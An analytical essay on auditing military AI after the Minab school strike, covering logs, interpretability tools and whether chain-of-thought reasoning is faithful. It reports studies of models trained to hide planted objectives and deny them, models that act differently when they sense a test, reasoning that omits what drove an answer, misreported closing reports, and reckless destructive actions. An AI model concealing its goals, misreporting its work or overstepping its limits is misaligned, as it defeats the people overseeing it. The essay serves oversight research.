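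With a complete log, investigators could search for every request to a language model that contained the Minab entry. If they found none, the model did not handle the entry. Interviews can hardly prove this, because an officer who read a summary may not know whether a person or a model wrote it. Without such a log, the Pentagon may be unable to say whether a model was involved, as it was with the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

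A log could also help resolve a dispute over what Maven was supposed to do. The Los Angeles Times reports that some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, and that nobody has explained why they thought so. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Yet Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, wrote in March that such platforms include functions that flag how recent the data are. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, so running the old entry through today's Maven would show only how the updated version behaves. Investigators would want to know which functions existed on 28 February, whether anyone had switched them on, and what appeared on the screen.

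Even a perfect log of Maven would have lacked the most important document, the analyst's 2019 note, if Maven could not reach it. Investigators had to find the note elsewhere. An audit record should therefore also list the databases that the system could search on the day, so that investigators know which ones it could not search.

### What the Pentagon has not disclosed

Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining gaps are in the records or only in what the Pentagon has released. Central Command declined to comment in March when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about AI's role. More than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary about it on 12 March, and NDTV reports that the Pentagon refused to respond publicly, citing its investigation.

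Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since.

Others have reached conclusions without the Pentagon's file. United Nations investigators found in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials thought AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, while people may have been unable to keep up. Their view covers the whole campaign and does not settle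 what happened at Minab.

### Causes, delay and secrecy

A log shows what a model wrote but not why, as critics of the audit view point out. Investigators can look for the reason by experiment if they have the full input and the version of the model used at the time. Suppose the model recommends a strike in 180 of 200 runs on the stored input, but in only 10 of 200 after they correct one outdated entry and change nothing else. The entry evidently made the difference, even though nobody has explained how the model processed it. The method is less conclusive when two documents support the same error, because removing only one may change nothing.

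A log also cannot record what an officer was thinking, but it can be used to check what the officer later says. An officer's claim to have studied the recent imagery is hard to believe if the log shows that nobody opened it. The legal test is whether relying on the information was reasonable, so this kind of evidence will often matter more than the model's inner workings.

The objection that an audit comes too late is correct for the people who died in Minab, but weaker for everyone who might be harmed later. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By O'Connor's figures, the American and Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 in the first month. With a searchable record, staff could have looked that same evening for other targets that depended on equally old entries. If one in 1,000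 of the remaining 12,000 targets had the same fault, that search could have caught 12. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir's new feature has already caught some anomalies.

This works only if someone reads the record during the operation, and the Pentagon does not seem well prepared for that. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials building AI projects for the military. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

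Secrecy is the hardest objection, because the force that made a mistake usually controls the record of it. A full log would also be extremely valuable to an enemy, because it would contain every question a headquarters asked and the secret documents behind each answer.

But secrecy can be partial. Inspectors general and members of congressional committees can read material that the public cannot. The Army gave the families of six soldiers killed in Kuwait a report of nearly 400 pages, with more than 50 blanked out, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*. The families got much less than they wanted, but more than the public has seen about Minab. On the day of a strike, a force could also publish the fingerprint of its log, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would let a court confirm years later that nobody had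 altered them.

Keeping a full record does not make a government release it. Airwars could name the dead from public information, but no outsider can reconstruct what was on an officer's screen. The Straits Times reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final Minab report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and it still describes the investigation as ongoing. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to delay.

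## The view that specialists should inspect the model's inner workings

Supporters of inspection want specialists to examine a model's internal computation before a military deploys it, because answers, citations and test scores can all look right while the model relies on the wrong cue. Even a complete log records only the model's inputs and outputs, not the computation that causes its answers.

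Suppose a model identifies ships that may be carrying banned cargo, and nearly every guilty ship in the test cases sails under the same flag. The model could score very well by relying on the flag. Its answers could even link to a suspicious line in the manifest, since guilty ships often have one. The fault would become apparent only when the model assessed an innocent ship under that flag or a guilty one under another.

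Someone could also plant a cue on purpose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on, and trained them not to admit the behaviours when asked. Some of the models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A headquarters could use such a model for months on fuel tables and leave rosters without noticing the bias.

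The commander would not take part in the inspection and would receive only its findings. For example, the specialists might report that this version of the model relies on the flag when the manifest is vague, and that an analyst should therefore check those cases.

### Probes, features, graphs and interventions

Specialists examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from methods that explain a single output, and describes both as early-stage.

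A probe tests for one chosen concept. To build one, the researcher runs the model on texts about that concept and works out which pattern of activity goes with it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model with three neurons whose average activity for cats is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To check a new text, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activity by its average for cats and adds up the results. Activity of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.70, which suggests the text is about cats, while activity of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08. Probes take little computation, but the researcher has to know what to look for, and a probe may detect information that the model never uses in its answer.

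Sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. They are needed because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very long list, then reconstructs the activations from those entries. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers name it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These names can be too narrow. For example, Astral Codex Ten notes that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

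An attribution graph traces how features lead from a model's input to its output. To build one, researchers first train a replacement model, which *Circuit Tracing* describes as a more interpretable approximation of parts of the original. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, remove the minor connections, and group features with similar meanings.

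The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

### From a medical case to a military one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model chose visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named.

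The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, activated mainly by the pregnancy and to a lesser extent by the blood pressure. A second group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of those disorders. The unnamed diagnosis of pre-eclampsia had therefore helped produce the original answer.

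A defence tester could similarly ask a model what reconnaissance should look for next, given reports that an enemy is moving engineers forward, delivering fuel and keeping radio silence. Suppose the model answers bridging equipment, which sounds sensible. The graph might show that the report about the engineers activated features for a river crossing, or that the answer depended mostly on the date, because the training text contained many articles about a famous crossing in the same month. The answer would be the same in both cases, but a model that relied on the date could raise false alarms every year around the anniversary.

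The tester could confirm this by changing the date and rerunning the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. The graph would give the tester a reason to try changing the date.

Graphs are not always this informative. In another of the medical cases, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model answered "chest pain". Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two likely heart conditions against each other. A tester who got a result like this would have no finding to pass on about how the model reached its answer, even though the answer was good.

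### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, reports a test of whether investigators could find an objective planted in a model without being told what it was. The developers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a bias toward recipes that include chocolate. The developers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this.

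Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. A force that buys a commercial model would not normally get that data, so the result is better evidence of what a developer can find than of what a customer can.

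Lindsey and colleagues later examined the inner workings of the same kind of model and found a feature that represented the invented study's biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they removed the conversation format. One of the listed biases was adding a verse about the poem itself, which the model tended to do when it wrote poems. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of that verse from about 48% to about 12%.

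Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a new method and an AI agent as the investigator. They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Agents with this tool sometimes found the root cause without any training data, but sparse autoencoders did not help.

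The audit was easier than a real one in at least one way, because the researchers applied the tool to a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for the biases. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An inspector facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

*AuditBench* is a broader test, and its results are less favourable to inspection. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the target model.

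The average effect of the tools that did look inside depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Success without and with inspection tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About 34% either way |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
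| Example conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

On average, inspection tools made the agent worse at auditing the models that had been trained more strongly not to confess. Those models are probably closest to what a competent saboteur would build. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

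Part of the problem was the agent doing the investigating. In one case, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the model had learned to cheat on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human specialist might have followed the clue, so *AuditBench* doesn't settle how well experts would do with the same tools.

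### Inspection before release

Anthropic has used these methods on models it was about to release, as well as on planted examples. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the tools for its alignment assessment, the part of testing that looks for unwanted behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which the model had to use a calculation tool on a sum whose answer was 491. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 instead and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

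The answer was right, so a test that scored only answers would have passed the model. The same habit would be dangerous in a headquarters if the tool were a working sensor and the model's estimate were wrong, because the commander would receive the estimate without learning that the sensor had contradicted it.

Inspection also helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed features of a Russian-speaking user well before the model's reply, so the researchers suspected a particular mistake in the data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

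It is less clear how much these findings affect the decision to release. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour testing period, which included interpretability specialists, before its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview in agentic tools. According to *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview report, this testing found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later.

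Anthropic reported that the later Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The model's internal activity indicated that it represented those actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Anthropic still released it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so inspection had not made the earlier estimate secure.

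### How much of a model an inspector can cover

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model had 30 million features but still left gaps, and the method did not explain attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words affect the current one.

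The descriptions in ordinary language have a different weakness, which is that they often include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. A sentence from one of these descriptions would be poor evidence in an inquiry unless another method supported it.

The work is also slow. A trained researcher can usually understand the overall picture from an informative graph within one or two hours, but follow-up experiments take longer. If only a quarter of prompts give a useful graph, 100 explanations would require about 400 prompts. Studying the useful graphs alone would take one specialist 100 to 200 hours, or two and a half to five working weeks. A team could meet the Pentagon's 30-day target for a modest number of prompts, but newer models are larger than the one in the study and give longer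 answers.

Long answers are harder to inspect because each graph explains only one step in producing the answer, typically the choice of a single word. A course of action may contain hundreds of words, so an inspector would have to pick out the few that matter, such as the name of a bridge.

An explanation of one answer also may not hold for similar answers. In the model with the hidden objective, the bias features strongly affected the extra verse in poems. But when the model answered a question about soup with chocolate, most of the influence came through separate connections that training had built up for recipes. An inspector who traced the first habit and assumed the second worked the same way would have been wrong. To vouch for a class of answers, an inspector has to find the same mechanism in many varied cases, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the 100 conversations.

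A clean inspection is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a planted behaviour, and their methods never raise a false alarm. At a detection rate of 22%, the average on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers that chance only to 8%. At 87%, the best rate on the easiest models, it lowers the chance to about 1.5%. Lindsey and colleagues say similarly that if their own methods found no problem, this would justify only "a very modest update".

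### Who holds the weights

An inspector has to run experiments on the model's weights. Suppliers of closed models keep these private, so the Pentagon would have to rely on inspections by companies that want to sell it the model. The results of an inspection, like a test record, apply only to the version examined.

Contracts could require a supplier to let government specialists run experiments on the supplier's computers, so that the weights would stay with the supplier. The specialists might still lack access to the training data, and few people have the skills to run such experiments.

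Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem of access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained tools for several of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in such models before and after extra training, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. A force that adapts an open model could do the same if it trusts the original model. Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it. A buyer who relied on the model's answers could easily think the knowledge was gone.

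### Whether inspectors need to understand everything

Some critics argue that nobody should vouch for a model until specialists fully understand it, which would rule out every current model. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes interpretability as very far from solved and quotes Anthropic's Chris Olah, who says that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

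Researchers have made some progress since Olah's remark. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron activity patterns his team audited in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, which would make neurons much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. Even if every neuron had a clear function, an inspector would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a plan.

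The best reply to these critics is that finding a fault takes far less understanding than proving there are none. The researchers who traced the Russian answers to bad training data did not need to understand Opus 4.6 completely. Leading laboratories have moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic. This reply supports using inspection to reject or repair a model, but it gives a commander little reason to trust a model that has passed inspection.

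### Whether inspection adds anything to testing

Sceptics can point to *AuditBench*, where the best tools worked entirely from outside the model. In its best example for sparse autoencoders, they helped the agent identify a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone, but two outside tools achieved 15 of 16. A tester with a limited budget should probably try more varied questioning first.

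Still, a test reveals a behaviour only if some question triggers it, and the people who planted the behaviour will have tried to make that unlikely. The bias feature in the hidden-objective model was active even in conversations unrelated to any of the biases. An inspector who noticed it would have had a reason to investigate before anyone asked a question that triggered a bias, such as one about poems or chocolate.

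A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs in Opus 4.6's activations that the model represented its situation as a test. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned a test, so outside testers who had only the text would have had no such warning. The measure is rough, and the signs also appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

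Inspecting a model's inner workings and questioning it work best together. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends judging inspection tools alongside a model's outputs, since anyone with access to the activations can almost certainly question the model too. In its experiments with planted biases, auditors without access to the model's internals did much better when the model wrote about its bias (correlation 0.79). Inspection should therefore matter most where a model writes little about what drives its answers.

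Language models may increasingly reason in ways that their written reasoning doesn't show. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

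## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A model's written reasoning may not show the steps that led to its answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. Hill and Blair compared models' written reasoning to the story of Santa Claus, and if the comparison is fair, a commander gains little by reading it closely.

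Experiments show that a model's written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT) often leaves out something that changed its answer, particularly when the model could have answered without writing any steps. When a task is too hard to answer without them, the steps usually do show how the model reached its answer. Many engineers assume that the steps are informative. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) counted 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used CoT, 17 of which treated it as a way to interpret the model.

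### What the reader may be looking at

Written reasoning, in the strict sense, is text that a model produces before its answer and that can influence the answer. A panel marked "reasoning" may instead show an explanation requested afterwards, which came too late to have any influence. The vendor may also show only a summary of either text, so the user cannot see what was left out.

Developers have reasons to withhold a model's original reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the answer. They propose that developers give access only to governments and other qualified outsiders. A defence ministry could require such access in a contract, but officers using a commercial portal would still see only what the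 vendor chose to display.

A reader who sees only a model's answer can miss what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models with downloadable weights. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. The answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases.

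OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on one set of health questions, Astra cited a planted influence in its final answers more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did, although its reasoning gave less sign of that influence. An audit record should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answer.

Statements about what a model did are easier to check than statements about why. If a model reports that it searched three databases, staff can compare this with the log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that in 0.18% of a set of training episodes, the model's closing report contradicted what it had done. The true rate is probably higher, because the automated check flagged only clear-cut cases. No log records a model's reasons, so researchers have to test statements about them by experiment.

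### An invented example with three supply routes

In an invented case, a staff officer asks a language model to rank three roads for a supply convoy, typing the northern road first, then the river road, then the southern road. The model ranks the northern road first and writes that this road has firm ground, cover from a ridge and only one bridge to cross.

A sceptical colleague repeats the request 60 times and changes only which road comes first in the list:

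| Listed first | Northern road wins | River road wins | Southern road wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern road | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| River road | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Southern road | 3 | 1 | 16 |

The model picks the road at the top of the list in 48 of 60 runs. If the order made no difference, it would pick the top road about 20 times, however good or bad the roads were, because each road is at the top in a third of the runs. The order therefore seems to account for about 28 of those 48 picks.

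The model's written reasoning justifies every choice by terrain. When the model picks the river road, the reason given is that the road is flat and short. When it picks the southern road, the reason given is that the road is out of range of enemy artillery. The list never appears in the reasoning. The argument for the northern road is unfaithful because it leaves out what made the difference, but its claim that the ground there is firm may well be true.

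### Planting a cue

Researchers run much the same experiment on a large scale. They ask a model questions with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. In the cases where the model moved towards that answer when given the cue, they count how often its reasoning mentioned the cue.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a similar way. The testers made a controlled change to the prompt, such as adding a hint, and a second model read Astra's reasoning to judge whether the change had influenced the answer. Across these and other tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. But in two of the tests, the difference remained even when Astra wrote at length. In those tests, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale", like the terrain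 argument in the route example.

How the cue reaches the model also matters, especially for staff tools that retrieve documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with cues about the user's views. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned. Some were plain summaries, and others were raw items, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

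The answers followed the preference about half the time. All 15 models recorded the decision to follow it less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. They also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

Telling the models to name their sources and state how each one shaped the answer did not reliably solve the problem. The instruction widened the gap between undisclosed influence from tools and undisclosed influence from user messages for four models and narrowed it for seven. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from user messages rose.

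A planning model that searches a headquarters' files could find an email in which the commander favours the northern road, rank that road first because of the email, and mention only terrain in its written reasoning. The commander might then take the model's agreement as independent confirmation. This seems a more serious risk than the model being influenced by the order of options in a list, because staff can shuffle a list but would not usually hide the commander's views from their own planning tool.

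Disclosure also varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of planted hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the model acknowledged this ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

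The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They added text that suggested a particular answer, and the models' answers shifted significantly, but the models' reasoning did not mention the added text (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Developers had not yet trained models to reason at length, so it was possible that later models would disclose more.

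*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), tested two models with that training. It added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard multiple-choice tests, a design that Young later copied. According to Young, when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Unfaithful reasoning in that study tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, but in OpenAI's broader set of tests, a reader could generally infer more from longer reasoning. An officer should therefore not take length as a sign of faithfulness.

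A model may also disclose some influences much more often than others. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A tester who tried only harmful hints would have concluded that the model almost always disclosed what influenced its answers.

Some researchers think these tests make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if the model does not mention the hint. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that Turpin's results contradict the simple assumption that the question affects the answer only through the written steps. The steps may still partly determine the answer. An officer who lists a road's merits without mentioning that a colleague suggested it may still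 have weighed those merits. This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false, but it would not help the commander in the route example, where the unmentioned influence usually decided the ranking.

### Changing the written steps

Researchers can also cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same after every change, the written steps probably did not produce it. In the route example, the officer could replace "firm ground" with "marsh" and see whether the answer is still the northern road.

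Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested Claude models and found, as Young reports, that the effect of the reasoning steps on the answer varied substantially from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after researchers had stopped the reasoning early or introduced errors. This is welcome if the model has recovered from a mistake, but it also means that the written reasoning does not always show how the model reached its answer.

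*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting text into the reasoning of models such as Qwen3-235B reliably changed their answers. Yet the models almost never mentioned the inserted text when it was extreme and obviously responsible for the new answer. They disclosed plausible insertions more often, but still to a limited extent. A model's explanation of its answer can therefore omit reasoning that shaped it.

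Customers often cannot run this kind of test. Anthropic, for instance, does not let commercial users write part of Claude's reasoning. A headquarters with a closed model can reorder a list, but it would need the developer's help to change "firm ground" to "marsh" halfway through the model's reasoning.

Davies and Bearman recommend several tests because each finds a different fault. Planting a cue can expose reasons that a model wrote to fit an answer it had already reached. Changing the steps can show whether the model needs the text, or needs it only as working space, regardless of its meaning. Rewording the text shows whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss. They found that no leading developer reports results for the full set of tests.

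### Unfaithful reasoning that nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, and models might do better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for answers that relied on a plainly illogical step the model did not acknowledge. Such steps were uncommon in the models that reasoned at length. People confirmed them in 5 of 114 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1, compared with 10 of 51 for the older Qwen 72B.

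The researchers then showed the models their own work in a separate session. Claude and DeepSeek R1 identified an illogical step in all of their confirmed cases. But Claude also flagged 47 questions in which people had confirmed no such fault, so only 5 of its 52 flags were right. A staff that relied on this check would spend most of its time on false alarms.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many more cases through experiments with altered prompts. In some, the model gave a wrong cause for its choice. In others, it left out an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted its action from the reasoning. Tools for inspecting the inner workings of Qwen3-8B, a small model, did not improve the results.

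A model's judgment can be flawed before it writes any reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judged sources and found that they responded to plausible-sounding methods but not to impossible numbers. Sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned first. An intelligence officer could read a model's careful paragraph about a source's methods without learning that the source's casualty figures are impossible.

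### Tasks that are too hard without written steps

The best evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from the non-profit evaluator METR. Turpin's cues, and most later ones, are so simple (for example, "the answer is A") that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR therefore made the clues harder in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that the models could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were simple, while others contained a calculation or a riddle. METR tested how well each model could decode the clues without writing out its reasoning, to identify those for which it needed written steps. In 21,272 runs with those clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning was plausibly unfaithful.

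METR used a fairly generous definition of faithful reasoning, which required the model either to mention the clue or to show every major step in decoding it. In METR's example, a model given the clue "7 + 8 * 2" writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This counts as faithful because the model shows the arithmetic, even though it made up the dream. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR had also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this may have made them mention the clues more often.

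An analyst who wants to know where a number came from would still find the arithmetic in a model's written reasoning very useful. Another model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used, and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases without one.

Two studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) support the view that the task matters, because reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

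A military planner may therefore have reason to trust some parts of a model's written reasoning more than others. A model calculating the fuel for 40 trucks over three stages of a journey may well need its written steps, and an officer can learn from them how it reached the total. Choosing the most promising of three roads doesn't require written steps, so a paragraph explaining the choice by the terrain could be a justification the model wrote after it had already chosen.

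Models also need written steps for fewer tasks than before. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and cites UK AI Security Institute tests which suggest that the length of task it can manage this way has grown about tenfold. METR's result may still hold for tasks that need the steps, but it would cover fewer of the tasks a staff cares about. A staff could check whether a particular task needs them by comparing the model's answers with and without written reasoning, but OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn Astra's reasoning off.

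### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a user might want an explanation to help them predict how the model will behave in a similar case. They asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted, once without the explanation and once with it, how the original model would answer after one or two details of the case changed.

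The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The overall finding also held when the predictors read the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations addressed to users.

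A model's own explanation improved predictions more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The improvement counts against the Santa Claus comparison, since a story with no connection to the truth would not improve predictions.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A commander who had read the first explanation would have expected the model to stay on course again.

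### Faithful arguments and sound arguments

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Whether it is also faithful depends on how the model arrived at the answer. The northern road can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model relied on firm ground, and the ground is firm. Use the road. | The model relied on a bridge that has since collapsed. Correct the map and ask again. |
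| Unfaithful | The list order decided, but the case for the road holds. Use the road and fix the prompt. | The list order decided, and the ground is marsh. Reject the road and fix the prompt. |

Staff who check the premises against the evidence will find that the bridge has collapsed. Because the model did rely on the bridge, its faithful explanation has helped them find the cause of the error. Correcting the map should change the model's answer, and staff can look for other plans that depended on the same entry.

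Checking the map will not reveal that the list order decided the ranking, since every statement about the terrain may be accurate. To find that out, staff have to vary details that should not matter, as the sceptical colleague did. Otherwise, after reading a good argument about firm ground, they may expect the model to avoid marsh next time, when it may just pick whichever road is listed first.

When deciding what to do, a commander can assess a sound argument on its merits regardless of what produced it, just as anyone can check the route through Fok and Weld's maze. A commander who has confirmed the ground, the cover and the bridge has good reasons to use the northern road. An investigator who wants to know why the model recommended that road would still have to rerun the stored prompt with changes.

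A ranking is harder to judge from the model's written reasoning. In the example, the model made a reasonable case for whichever road it had chosen, and every statement in that case could be true. The commander needs the same facts about all three roads, including the drawbacks of the one the model ranked first.

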